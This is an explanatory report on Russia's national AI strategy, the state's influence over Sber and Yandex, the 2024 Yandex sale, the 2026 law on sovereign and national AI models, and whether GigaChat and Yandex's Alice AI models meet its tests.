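# Russia's national AI strategy and the roles of Sber and Yandex

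## The national AI strategy and who controls Sber and Yandex

Russia's national AI strategy is the state's plan for developing artificial intelligence up to 2030. President Vladimir Putin approved it by decree in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024. Russia's best-known language models are GigaChat, made by Sber, the country's largest bank, and YandexGPT, made by Yandex, its largest internet company. The state owns a majority of Sber. A Dutch company listed on Nasdaq in New York owned Yandex until 2024, when it sold the business to Russian investors. Russian rules capped the sale price at half the assessed value.

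### The 2019 strategy

The strategy is an appendix to presidential decree No. 490 of 10 October 2019. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides an English translation. The strategy's broad goals are a better quality of life, national security and the rule of law, and a competitive economy with leading positions in AI worldwide.

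Most of the aims for 2030 have no numerical targets. By then, Russian makers of AI software should be among the world market leaders, Russian universities should rank among the best in the field, the shortage of specialists should be over, and Russian microprocessors should be in wide use at home and abroad. Other aims were due in 2024, including Russian processors that matched foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency. But the main Russian designs depended on factories in Taiwan, which stopped deliveries after the invasion of Ukraine, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*.

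Technological sovereignty is one of seven principles that bind everyone who carries out the strategy. It means ensuring "the necessary level" of Russian self-sufficiency in AI, partly through the "predominant use" of domestic technology. The necessary level is undefined, and predominant use allows some foreign technology, so a ministry could respect the principle and still run Russian software on foreign chips. Another principle forbids restricting competition between Russian AI organisations. Putin's subsequent orders fit poorly with it. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Adopts National Strategy for Development of Artificial Intelligence*, they in effect made a group of large corporations answerable for the strategy, among them Sberbank, Gazprom Neft, Rosatom and Russian Railways. Yandex, which then had a Dutch parent, is not among the six companies the article names.

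Analysts at CSET found that the strategy had vague measures of progress, no enforcement and no indication of whether the money existed. They expected state-owned and state-affiliated companies to carry out most of it because private investment in Russian AI was so small. Their criticism of the measures is somewhat unfair, since the decree left numerical targets to a later government action plan, but their view of the role of state companies has proved more accurate.

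The government and its Ministry of Digital Development are formally responsible for the strategy, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *National Strategy for AI Development*. *Coordinating the AI Research Agenda in Russia*, by the Ministry of Economic Development, describes the ministry's work with the country's AI research centres. In February 2026, Putin put a presidential commission above the ministries to coordinate them, according to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*.

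### What changed in February 2024

The first version of the strategy, published three years before ChatGPT appeared, mentions natural language processing but not large language models. In November 2023 Putin told an AI conference that a new edition was coming because the technology had moved so fast. The first item he named was more research on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and large language models, as Interfax reported in *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. Decree No. 124 followed on 15 February 2024 and added definitions of terms such as "large generative models", according to DataGuidance's legal briefing *Russia*. The revised strategy also promises support for developing large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters (Evgeny Osadchuk, *On the Main Trends for the Development of Artificial Intelligence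 Technologies*, 2025). Osadchuk works at Digital Economy, a non-profit whose working group took part in the revision.

The other large addition to the strategy concerns sanctions. The 2019 version described the obstacle abroad as a few leading companies building barriers against latecomers. A passage from the 2024 version, quoted by the state news agency TASS, instead blames "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" for new difficulties, including too little computing capacity, underdeveloped Russian AI products and a lack of skilled people.

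The revision also set numerical targets. Annual sales of AI development and operation services should rise from 12 billion roubles in 2022 to at least 60 billion by 2030, or about 22% a year. Universities should produce 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from 3,000. The share of citizens who trust AI should rise from 55% to at least 80%.

The largest figure by far is the expected gain for the whole economy, which the Institute of the Information Society, in *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024), gave as up to 11.2 trillion roubles. The law firm KKMP, in *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry*, gives it as at least 11 trillion. Nearly all of the gain would have to come from banks, factories and ministries using AI, since sales of AI itself are much smaller. Estimates of those sales depend on what is counted. Ignatov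 and Kerimi (2025), in *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, put the Russian AI market of 2022 at 650 billion roubles, more than fifty times the strategy's baseline for the same year.

### How companies build a language model

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. It stores what it learns in its parameters, or weights, which are often billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Some developers publish the weights. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and change it, and the original developer cannot switch it off. A company that wants its own model can therefore train one from scratch, starting from random numbers, which for a large model takes thousands of advanced chips, or it can take open weights and train them further, for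 instance on Russian books and web pages. The private Russian bank T-Bank did the latter with models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and The Russia Program reports the bank's own estimate that this saves up to 90% of the cost. But a company in T-Bank's position usually lacks the data and methods used to train the original model, so it could not make that model again.

### How the state controls Sber

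*The Kremlin*, from the Indian foreign-policy institute Gateway House, gives the Finance Ministry's stake in Sberbank as 50%. The exact holding is 50% plus one share, which gives the state a majority in shareholder votes. The central bank held the stake until 2020, when the government bought it with money from the National Wealth Fund, Russia's reserve of oil and gas income. Finance Minister Anton Siluanov went on to chair the bank's supervisory board.

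German Gref has run the bank since 2007, after seven years as Russia's economy minister. His title is President and Chairman of the Executive Board, as given in the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), an account of Putin touring an AI exhibition with Gref at his side. Gref took up technology early. Aleksei Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, recalls him saying in 2016 that the digital economy could offer an alternative to dependence on oil and gas. (Kiselev, an economist, helped organise Sber's technology panel at the St. Petersburg economic forum that year, and now thinks its title, "Adapt or Die", reads like a bad joke.)

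In the summer of 2019, shortly before the strategy came out, Sberbank signed an agreement with the government on developing AI (Gokhberg, Turovets and Vishnevskiy, *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, 2025). It dropped "bank" from its brand in 2020. Besides GigaChat, it makes the image generator Kandinsky, and it owns 30% of Cognitive Pilot, which builds self-driving systems for farm machinery and trams.

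Sber is a profit-seeking company with private shareholders, not a government department. But the state can vote to replace its management, a power it has never had at Yandex.

### Yandex under its Dutch parent

Yandex started as a search engine in 1997. In 2007 its owners put the business under a Dutch holding company, Yandex N.V., which raised $1.3 billion by selling shares on Nasdaq in 2011. Shares with extra votes gave Arkady Volozh, the main founder, a share of the votes far larger than his economic stake.

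The state first gained a formal hold on Yandex through Sberbank. In 2009 Yandex N.V. issued the bank a single "priority share" for one euro. The share let Sberbank veto any attempt by one investor, or several acting together, to acquire more than 25% of the company, but gave it no power over products or staff. In practice, a foreign buyer could not take over Russia's main search engine without a state bank's consent.

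Ten years later a member of parliament, Anton Gorelkin, proposed capping foreign ownership of important Russian internet companies at 20%, and Yandex's share price fell sharply. Under threat of this law, Yandex restructured in November 2019, moving the priority share from Sberbank to a new Public Interest Foundation, whose board included people from universities, non-profit bodies and Yandex's own management. The restructuring also tightened the limits on foreign influence. The threshold for a veto dropped from 25% to 10%, and the foundation gained two seats on the Yandex N.V. board and a say over any transfer of key technology or of Russian users' personal data. Gorelkin withdrew his bill.

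Sberbank and Yandex used to be business partners. Sberbank bought three quarters of the payment service Yandex.Money in 2013, and in 2018 it invested 30 billion roubles in the shopping site Yandex.Market. Each company held 45% of Yandex.Market, and employees held the rest. Sberbank was also building its own online services, and in 2020 the two companies divided the ventures. Yandex paid 42 billion roubles for Sberbank's stake in Yandex.Market, and Sberbank paid 2.4 billion for Yandex's remaining stake in the payment service. They have competed since then, including in language models.

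### War, sanctions and the 2024 sale

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and within days Nasdaq halted trading in Yandex shares. The European Union sanctioned Tigran Khudaverdyan, the company's deputy chief executive, in March. It sanctioned Volozh in June, arguing that Yandex promoted state media in its search results and pushed down content critical of the Kremlin, and Volozh resigned. The EU did not sanction Yandex itself, but the United States imposed full blocking sanctions on Sberbank in April. In September Yandex transferred its news service and its blogging platform Zen to VK, a social-media company controlled by subsidiaries of the state gas company Gazprom, in exchange for a food-delivery business. This gave a state-linked owner the most politically sensitive part of Yandex well before the whole company was sold.

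In November 2022 the Dutch board said it was looking for a way to separate the Russian business from the rest of the group. A month later Alexei Kudrin, a former finance minister with long-standing ties to Putin, joined Yandex as an adviser. On 5 February 2024 the board announced that Yandex N.V. would sell the Russian business, which brought in more than 95% of the group's revenue, for 475 billion roubles, then about $5.2 billion. Roughly half would be paid in Chinese yuan and the rest in Yandex N.V.'s own shares.

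The price of 475 billion roubles was low because Russia required it to be. Owners from countries that Moscow classes as unfriendly, including the Netherlands, needed a government commission's permission to sell Russian assets. The commission insisted on a discount of at least 50% from fair value, so the business was assessed at 950 billion roubles or more, and the sellers gave up at least 475 billion. Russia raised the minimum discount to 60% in October 2024, and under that rule a business worth 950 billion could have sold for no more than 380 billion. The assessed value was also a wartime figure, whereas in late 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, investors had valued the whole group at around $30 billion.

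The buyers acted through a Russian investment fund. Yandex's senior managers took 35% of the fund, and the venture investor Alexander Chachava took 25%. The private oil company Lukoil and Pavel Prass, who runs a company that keeps records for investment funds, took 15% each. Alexander Ryazanov, a former Gazprom executive, took 10%. Yandex N.V. said that none of them was under Western sanctions at the time. The deal closed in two steps, in May and on 15 July 2024, and a new Russian parent company listed its shares in Moscow in July.

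The Russian company kept YandexGPT, the brand, the search engine, nearly all the staff and the data centres in Russia, including the Chervonenkis supercomputer. Ignatov and Kerimi list it as the highest-ranked of Russia's six machines in the TOP500, a world ranking of supercomputers, at 75th. The Dutch company kept a data centre in Finland and several young businesses abroad, in cloud computing, data labelling, self-driving cars and online education. Engineers who had left Russia after the invasion formed much of its workforce. It renamed itself Nebius Group and now rents out computing power for AI. Volozh became its chief executive after the EU lifted its sanctions on him. In 2025 Nebius signed a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft. Kiselev thinks no company based in Russia could have won it, because of sanctions and because no global corporation wants Russian agencies near its data.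 Nebius had 1,371 employees that year and Yandex almost 37,000.

### Exit or transfer?

Yandex N.V. presented the sale as the best outcome available to shareholders, staff and users after the war had made the old structure unworkable. Much of this account is credible. Yandex had its own reasons to split, since its shares no longer traded in New York, its founder was under sanctions and its engineers were leaving. It also negotiated for more than a year, and its shareholders voted on the terms.

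Critics of the Kremlin see the Yandex sale as a transfer under pressure. A government commission had to approve it, state rules halved the price, and the beneficiaries were Russian investors acceptable to the authorities. Other founders fared worse. Gateway House lists forced transfer of ownership among the ways the Kremlin shapes Russian AI, and its main example is Oleg Tinkov, the founder of what is now T-Bank, who says he had to sell his 35% stake without any chance to negotiate after he condemned the war. Nothing on the public record of the Yandex deal shows pressure as direct as that. The two readings of the deal are still compatible, since the war gave the Dutch parent its reason to leave and the Russian state set the terms of its exit.

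The state's influence over Yandex today is harder to establish. Ignatov and Kerimi write that Sber, Yandex and VK are "directly or indirectly managed by the government". Ignatov works at a Russian state academy, so this is not simply the view of an exiled opponent, but the article does not explain how the government would manage Yandex. Shareholdings connect Sber and VK to the state, but no such link can be traced for Yandex, since no state body appeared among the fund's investors. The state also has means of influence that do not depend on ownership. From September 2023, while Yandex still had its Dutch parent, Russian taxi services had to give the FSB, the domestic security service, round-the-clock access to their ride data. Ownership has since gained legal significance because the AI law of July 2026 creates a category of "sovereign" models, for which only developers under Russian control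 can qualify (Interfax, 2026).

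## How Sber and Yandex take part in making AI policy

In February 2019 Putin told the government to write a national AI strategy, and officials passed the job to Sberbank. The internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group and the oil company Gazprom Neft reportedly contributed, but Sberbank was in charge of the text, according to *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2020), an article in the foreign-policy journal *Orbis*. Putin signed the strategy that October. Sberbank also prepared a technology roadmap for AI and the first version of a federal spending programme, so by August 2020 it had drafted all three documents that set out Russia's civilian AI policy.

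There is little evidence of what the Kremlin changed in the draft strategy, so it is unclear how much of the final content its drafters decided. The funding in the other two documents is easier to trace.

### The roadmap and the federal project

The roadmap was part of a government programme for seven technologies, which also included robotics, virtual reality and quantum computing. The government held a competition to choose who would plan each one. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, took quantum computing, and the defence conglomerate Rostec took 5G mobile networks and blockchain. Sberbank took AI. Rostec's subsidiaries had applied for six other fields but not AI. Sberbank's 2019 agreement with the government on AI fits this pattern of giving each technology to a large state company.

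After several revisions, the government approved the AI roadmap in October 2019. Sberbank estimated its cost up to 2024 at 392 billion roubles, including about 57 billion from the federal budget. More than a third of the total was for systems that make or support decisions, and 16% was for natural language processing, the field that later produced GigaChat. Automated decisions are useful to banks, for instance on loans, but also to many other businesses, so the split does not prove that Sberbank acted out of self-interest.

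In the February 2020 version of the roadmap, the total fell to 244 billion roubles, but the federal share rose to 91 billion. Sberbank offered 112 billion of its own money, including 55 billion for AI in its own business, 34 billion for AI software and 13 billion for scientific research. More than a fifth of all spending under the national plan would therefore have gone into the operations of the company that drafted it. This was not a subsidy, but as Petrella and colleagues point out, Sberbank would probably have made these investments anyway, and the roadmap let Gref present them as a service to the country.

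Sberbank had less success securing public money. The spending programme, the AI Federal Project, added yearly targets and a budget to the strategy, which CSET had criticised as vague. Universities were to train 4,241 AI specialists in 2024, up from 650 in 2019, and the state was to support 1,199 companies. Sberbank's original plan called for 90.5 billion roubles from the federal budget through 2024. When the government approved the project in August 2020, during the pandemic, it cut this to 29.4 billion, less than a third. A month later it proposed only 16.5 billion for 2021 to 2023.

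### Did distrust of Yandex leave planning to Sberbank?

Yandex was a more obvious choice than Sber to plan AI policy. Its voice assistant, Alice, held 77% of the Russian market, and its driverless cars had covered more than two million miles by February 2020. Petrella and colleagues argue that the Kremlin turned to Sber, a state bank, partly because it did not trust Yandex. Putin had insinuated that the Americans on Yandex's board were agents of foreign influence. Most of the planning also took place before November 2019, when Yandex changed its governance to satisfy the authorities.

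Their main evidence that distrust affected the planning itself is that Yandex did not apply to draft a roadmap for any technology, which they take as a sign that its relations with the Kremlin ruled out a major role. The inference is plausible but weak. As a private company with shareholders in New York, Yandex had other reasons not to volunteer for state planning, and Rostec, which the Kremlin trusted, did not apply for the AI roadmap either.

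The article also gives two reasons for choosing Sberbank that would have applied even if Yandex had been on good terms with the Kremlin. Before Gref took over, many Russians knew the bank for its Soviet-style bureaucracy, and they credited his spending on technology with making it more efficient. The Kremlin wanted other state bodies to follow its example. Some officials may also have wanted to keep AI from coming under the sole control of the military and the security services. The Defence Ministry had published its own ten-point plan in March 2018, which proposed a national AI centre and gave the leading role to government bodies.

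### The AI Alliance

In early November 2019 Gref announced an industry association, the AI Alliance, supervised by the economy ministry. The founders were Sberbank, Yandex, Mail.ru Group, Gazprom Neft, the telecoms company MTS and the state-owned Russian Direct Investment Fund. Yandex joined before 18 November, when it published its plan for the new governance structure. It could therefore help found the body through which large technology companies would lobby the government, whatever the Kremlin thought of the company's ownership.

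This narrows the argument about distrust but doesn't refute it. Petrella and colleagues mention Yandex's membership and its contribution to the strategy, but claim it played a secondary role. They also found little visible cooperation within the Alliance in its first year, so membership was of little value. Rivalry between Sberbank and Yandex may be one reason. The two companies were dividing up their joint ventures in 2020, and that September Yandex agreed to buy Sberbank's competitor Tinkoff, now T-Bank, though the deal fell through within a month.

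The Alliance's one clear success was its lobbying for "regulatory sandboxes", temporary legal regimes that let companies test a technology under looser rules than ordinary law allows. They became available in January 2021. Yandex, which was testing driverless cars and delivery robots, had at least as much to gain from them as Sberbank. This is the clearest case in these years of companies asking for a policy and getting it, and their success did not depend on state ownership.

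### AI Journey

Putin appears publicly with Sber at its annual conference, AI Journey. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told reporters before the 2026 conference that Putin takes part every year, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. The 2025 conference took place at Sberbank's headquarters in Moscow, where the bank's first humanoid robot, Green, danced for the president, TASS reported in *Putin delivering speech at international AI conference in Moscow*. Gref moderated the main discussion. Putin thanked Sberbank and the AI Alliance for their work, according to a flattering sponsored article in the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula.

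Each year Putin tours an exhibition before he speaks. In 2024 he saw GigaChat and Sber's smart devices with Gref and Maxim Oreshkin, the deputy chief of staff in the presidential administration, the Kremlin reported. In 2025 the exhibits included Yandex's generative model Alice AI alongside assistants based on GigaChat, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. But Sber, Yandex's main competitor, organised the event, and Sber's chief executive walked beside the president.

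Putin uses his speech at the conference to announce policy, and decrees have followed quickly. He promised the revised strategy there in November 2023 and signed it less than three months later. On 19 November 2025 he told the government and his own administration to create a headquarters, or task force, to lead the AI industry, and he created the presidential commission about three months later. According to KKMP, Putin said the government's existing analytical centre, formally under the Ministry of Digital Development, lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry.

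The national plan for putting AI to use took longer. Putin called for one in the same speech, and on 10 April 2026 he met officials and the heads of Russian technology companies at the Kremlin. They mainly discussed faster adoption of AI and a lasting technological base inside Russia, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). Putin again instructed the government to develop a plan, with the aim of using AI across all sectors by 2030, and stressed the need to promote Russian products abroad, according to RT's *Putin orders major AI project* (2026). The plan was ready by 24 November, two days before the next AI Journey opened.

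At that conference, on 26 November 2026, Putin proposed updating the strategy and approving the plan. Reports differ on what he meant by 2036. *Putin Proposed Updating Russia's AI Strategy to 2036* (Balakirev, 2026), in Vesti, quotes him as proposing to update the strategy "designed to run until 2036", which sounds like a description of the existing document. The headline of *Putin Proposed Updating the AI Development Strategy* (2026), in the online newspaper Vek, applies the date to the action plan instead. The business daily Kommersant mentions 2036 in its opening sentence but ends by saying that the strategy signed in 2019 and updated in 2024 covers the period to 2030 (*Putin Proposed Updating the National AI Strategy*, 2026).

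The existing strategy runs to 2030. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko gave the same end date at an earlier AI Journey, according to HSE University in Moscow. The most likely explanation is that the new edition runs to 2036 and Putin conflated the two editions. That date would also match Russia's national development goals, which a decree of May 2024 set for 2030 with an outlook to 2036.

Several other proposals from the 2026 conference would help Russian AI companies. Putin suggested that operating systems should offer users a choice of AI models, that the state and private investors should build data centres together, and that more digitised data should be available for training Russian models, according to headlines in Kommersant. A choice of models could bring GigaChat and Alice to users whose phones come with a foreign assistant. Putin also warned that AI needs colossal investment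 with no guarantee of a return, and said that banks, the host's industry, must take this into account, Vek reported. The conference gives Gref exceptional access to the president and to the ministers in the audience, but nothing in these accounts shows that a particular proposal came from Sber.

### The presidential commission

Dmitry Grigorenko and Oreshkin co-chaired the commission that Putin created in February 2026. Grigorenko was a deputy prime minister and head of the government's staff, and Oreshkin represented the presidential administration. Oreshkin already knew the companies involved because he was economy minister in 2019, when the AI Alliance came under that ministry.

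The members included Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, FSB director Alexander Bortnikov, and the ministers for finance, economic development and digital development. Gref and Tigran Khudaverdyan, formerly Yandex's deputy chief executive, were also members. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* names ten people, eight of whom held state office.

The commission's main task is to coordinate federal agencies, the central bank, regional governments and other organisations that develop or use AI. It also analyses "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinates the response to them. Putin ordered every regional leader to set up a similar commission by 1 June 2026. The head of the FSB now has the same formal standing on the commission as the head of Sberbank, so if officials chose the bank in 2019 partly to keep AI away from the security services, that arrangement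 has ended.

Sber has stronger representation than its one seat would give it, because Finance Minister Anton Siluanov, another of the original members, has also chaired the bank's supervisory board. He sat on that board on behalf of the state, however, so he could bring the government's wishes to the bank as easily as the bank's wishes to the government.

It is less clear who represents Yandex. Meduza, an independent Russian outlet in exile, describes Khudaverdyan as a former executive, but Kommersant wrote in November 2026 that the members included representatives of both Sber and Yandex. Khudaverdyan may represent the company in practice, or a serving executive may also be a member. Either way, Yandex now takes part in a body that reports to the president. This would have been hard to imagine in 2019, when a bill in parliament threatened the company's foreign ownership, but its sale to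 Russian owners in 2024 removed the most obvious objection.

### Author or contractor?

Sber's role in making AI policy can be read either as a company writing policy that benefits it, or as the Kremlin giving work to a bank it controls and later making more of the decisions itself.

The argument that Sber authored AI policy relies mainly on events in 2019 and 2020, when the bank drafted the documents, chose how to divide the field into technologies and counted its own investments towards the national total. Whoever prepares a plan also decides which options officials see, and keeps that influence even when a minister later cuts the budget. Gref's position adds to Sber's influence. He announced the Alliance, hosts the conference and sits on the commission.

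However, the view that the state delegated AI planning to the companies explains more of the evidence. Putin ordered the strategy, the government sent the roadmap back for revision, and the federal project lost two thirds of its proposed funding before approval. When Putin decided in 2025 that AI policy needed firmer leadership, he put a deputy prime minister and one of his own senior aides in charge, rather than Sber or the Alliance. Petrella and colleagues wrote that the government outsourced planning to state companies in 2019. By 2026 it had taken back coordination but kept the companies as advisers and suppliers.

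Even so, a recent appointment has made the separation between the state and Sber less clear. Grigorenko left the government in October 2026. By 19 October the business newspaper Vedomosti was describing him as the government's former overseer of AI and reporting predictions that he would become Gref's deputy and take charge of microelectronics. On 11 November Sberbank's supervisory board approved him as deputy chairman of the executive board, on Gref's recommendation and subject to the central bank's consent. According to Kommersant, his duties include relations with the federal and regional authorities, which cover the use of AI in the public sector.

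On 26 November, the day he spoke at AI Journey, Putin removed Grigorenko from the commission and made Chernyshenko co-chair in his place, Kommersant reported. On paper, Grigorenko had therefore remained co-chair of the state's main AI body for fifteen days after Sber's board approved his new job. There is no evidence that he used the position to favour the bank, and his move to Sber could equally give the Kremlin a trusted former official inside its management. But Sber now has an executive who recently helped run national AI policy, and his job includes dealing with public bodies that may buy its products.

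## What the law calls a sovereign model, and whether GigaChat and YandexGPT qualify

### The argument for Russian models

Putin argues that Russia needs its own language models to avoid dependence on others. At AI Journey in November 2025, and again a year later, he warned that whoever makes such models can influence what people think, and that a country without its own could be cut off. In April 2026 he asked for products that were as sovereign as possible. According to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), Russia should develop and train foundation models without relying on foreign algorithm libraries.

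Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, has called the countries with their own large language models a new "nuclear club". He wants Russia to have original models, not foreign ones that Russian companies have retrained. This distinction favours Sber over Yandex, whose main model started from Chinese weights. But as chair of the AI Alliance's supervisory board, Vedyakhin said in a statement published by the Alliance that Yandex's models, including the Alice AI family, are part of the foundation of Russia's sovereign AI.

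A Russian company could lose access to a service such as ChatGPT, which runs on its owner's computers. The risk is much smaller with an open-weight model, where the company would lose at most the next version. Open weights give less protection against foreign influence, because a company that retrains Alibaba's model Qwen starts from a system trained on text that Alibaba chose, and the company may not know what that text was. The fear of losing access is therefore a reason to keep copies of good open models, but the case for training from scratch depends more on influence and on the possibility that Chinese companies will stop publishing their weights.

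### The tests in the 2026 law

Putin signed the law "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies" on 26 July 2026. The government had sent the bill to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 25 June, and deputies passed it in three readings on 7 and 8 July, according to the legal news agency RAPSI's *State Duma Adopts Law on Sovereign and National AI Models* (2026). The law covers only large foundation models. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that these must have at least one billion parameters and be able to perform many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. The parameter threshold is low compared with Sber's current flagship, which has 432 billion. A Duma committee proposed refining the criterion, but it stayed in the text.

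The law creates two privileged categories, sovereign and national models, which share several conditions. The developer must be a Russian company in which the state, a region, a municipality or Russian citizens without a second citizenship control more than 50% of the votes. The model must answer requests and store data in Russian data centres owned by Russian companies. It must also pass a check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law leaves the procedure for this check to the government.

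The Russian developer of a sovereign model must carry out every stage of the model's life cycle and be able to reproduce the whole development process, including training. A national model can include foreign components, even another large foundation model, if they have an open licence, but its Russian developer must determine and modify its essential characteristics, such as its structure and adjustable parameters. The government will decide which characteristics are essential.

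Only these two categories receive state support under the law, according to *Law on Support for the Development of AI Technologies* (2026) by the law firm Firm.One. Developers can get training data from government information systems. They can also train on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully, or if the work is public and open to analysis without technical restrictions.

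The government can also decide where organisations may use only sovereign or national models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example of a sensitive area. The government needs the central bank's agreement to impose this restriction in banking and other financial markets. Systems that already use large foundation models are exempt until 1 September 2032, provided they process and store their data in Russia.

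Sovereign and national models both receive support, so the distinction matters most if the government requires only sovereign models for some purpose, which the wording allows. National models would then be excluded. The law adds no penalties of its own.

Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026, but the rules on sovereign and national models don't start until 1 March 2027. So no model legally holds either status yet, even if its maker or the press calls it sovereign or national.

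### What changed during drafting

The Ministry of Digital Development wrote the original bill, and the government approved it only after serious revision, according to CNews's *How Russia Will Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first version had 21 articles and covered AI in general. It required sovereign and national models to be trained only on data of Russian origin and developed only by Russian citizens. It also created a category of "trusted" models for government bodies and critical infrastructure, and set out in detail how liability would be divided among developers and others.

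Business representatives objected that the rules would raise the cost of using AI, delay new products and push development abroad. Companies also pointed out that no Russian model met all the criteria for sovereignty, because all of them used foreign components and open datasets. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* describes these objections, summarising reports by the Russian newspapers RBC, Izvestia and Kommersant. The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, an official body of legal experts, also criticised the draft. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the adopted text as a framework that mainly gives developers incentives.

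The revised bill had 13 articles. The government dropped the trusted category, the detailed liability rules and the requirements for Russian data and Russian citizens. Izvestia reported that the new version contained no power to ban foreign neural networks, and Grigorenko, then still in the government, said businesses would remain free to choose their technology. His assurance is only partly accurate because, although the law contains no general ban, the government can exclude foreign models from particular uses, and the banking provision shows that this power can apply to private companies.

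Sber had a clear interest in the change to the data rule because it trained GigaChat largely on foreign text. Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch and a prominent lobbyist for the Russian IT industry, said the law would in effect cement a monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). But her criticism, as bne reports it, includes no evidence that either company lobbied for particular wording. Meduza's summary attributes the objections to business representatives in general, and many smaller companies that build on foreign models also wanted looser rules.

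Her concern about the law's effects has better support. Deputies rejected a simpler route to national status for small and medium-sized businesses and a proposal for state cloud platforms and data centres where developers could train such models. Either change would have helped companies that lack the resources of Sber or Yandex. Firm.One warns that high entry costs, state support and reserved markets could lead the competition authority to treat the leading developers as dominant companies. Those developers would then face limits on refusing others access to large datasets or offering them discriminatory terms.

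### GigaChat: Russian training and borrowed designs

A model's architecture, the design of its parts and how they process text, is separate from its weights. A company can copy a published architecture and train its own weights from scratch, which is how Sber says it built GigaChat.

*GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by a team at Sber's subsidiary SaluteDevices, describes an open model with 20 billion parameters, "created from scratch". The model uses a mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into smaller parts, called experts, and activates only some of them for each piece of text. About 3.3 billion parameters are active at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run the model. The team followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's approach to assigning text to experts.

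The model's files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, also show DeepSeek's influence. *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, which Sber published through its ai-sage account, has a "deepseek" tag and includes code files named after DeepSeek. These files define the architecture, so they are not evidence that Sber copied DeepSeek's weights.

The training data was also largely foreign. The web portion came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages maintained by an American non-profit, and contained 4.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Nearly 64% of it was English and 26% Russian. The team added books, scientific papers and a public collection of computer code. Under the first draft of the law, this model could not have qualified as sovereign, even though Sber trained it.

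Sber later built much larger models. It said GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, which has about 702 billion parameters, was inspired by DeepSeek V3 but trained from scratch on Sber's own collection of text. Its successor, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, shares two techniques with DeepSeek V3: multi-head latent attention, which compresses the model's working record of the text so far, and multi-token prediction, which lets it predict several tokens at once.

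ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5* collection dates from July 2026. The flagship, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, has 432 billion parameters, of which 28 billion are active at a time. Some of its layers keep DeepSeek's form of attention, while others use GatedDeltaNet, a published method that processes long texts with less computation. Sber says it designed this combination itself, along with a training method that kept the model stable.

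Version 3.5 was probably trained from random weights, though its model card does not state this. Sber said the earlier generation was trained that way, and the new model differs in size and structure from the DeepSeek models on the card, so Sber could not simply have loaded their weights. Sber has also published versions of the weights saved during training, which outside researchers can compare with other models. In July 2026, bne reported that tests by the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe had found GigaChat to be the only one of five leading Russian model families not built on Qwen.

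### Yandex: from Qwen to its own weights

Yandex's current user-facing flagship is Alice AI LLM, introduced in October 2025 as part of the product family that followed YandexGPT. The company's technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), confirms that the model started from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Yandex then trained on several trillion more tokens, with an emphasis on Russian. An earlier Yandex model also started from Qwen weights. In documentation quoted by bne, Yandex said that starting from Qwen3 took roughly a tenth as long as starting from random weights.

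By this standard, Sber's 2025 criticism of YandexGPT was partly justified. The GigaChat paper said Yandex disclosed too little about its training methods and had not trained its models fully on Russian texts. But most of GigaChat's own web data was not Russian either, and Yandex has since become much more open.

In September 2026 Yandex released two models trained from scratch. CNews' *Yandex Releases Alice AI Search Pretrain* (2026) reported the first on 11 September. AliceAI-Foundation followed ten days later, with 80 billion parameters and a main training stage of 17.5 trillion tokens. Development took about six months, including rebuilding the training data. Yandex doubled the share of factual web text, according to Darth Sahara's *Yandex Opens an 80-Billion-Parameter Language Model Trained from Scratch* (2026).

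RT's *Yandex Creates Sovereign Language Model Alice AI Foundation* (2026) said the new model contained no foreign components. That fairly describes the weights but not the design, which uses Kimi Delta Attention, a method from the Chinese company Moonshot that reduces the computing resources needed to handle long texts. The model is an experiment rather than a replacement for Yandex's flagship. According to Open Systems' *Yandex Releases Its New AI Model* (2026), Yandex is using it to test designs for a future reasoning model that will let Alice carry out tasks for users.

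### Do the models pass?

The table applies the law's main tests to both flagship models and to Yandex's new experimental model. The likely categories are based on the assumption that each model passes the values check.

| Test | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Alice AI LLM | AliceAI-Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 billion parameters | 432 billion | 235 billion | 80 billion |
| Russian control of the developer | Yes | Probably | Probably |
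| Starting weights | Probably random | Alibaba's Qwen3 | Random |
| Developer can repeat all the training | Probably | No | Probably |
| Likely category | Sovereign | National | Sovereign |

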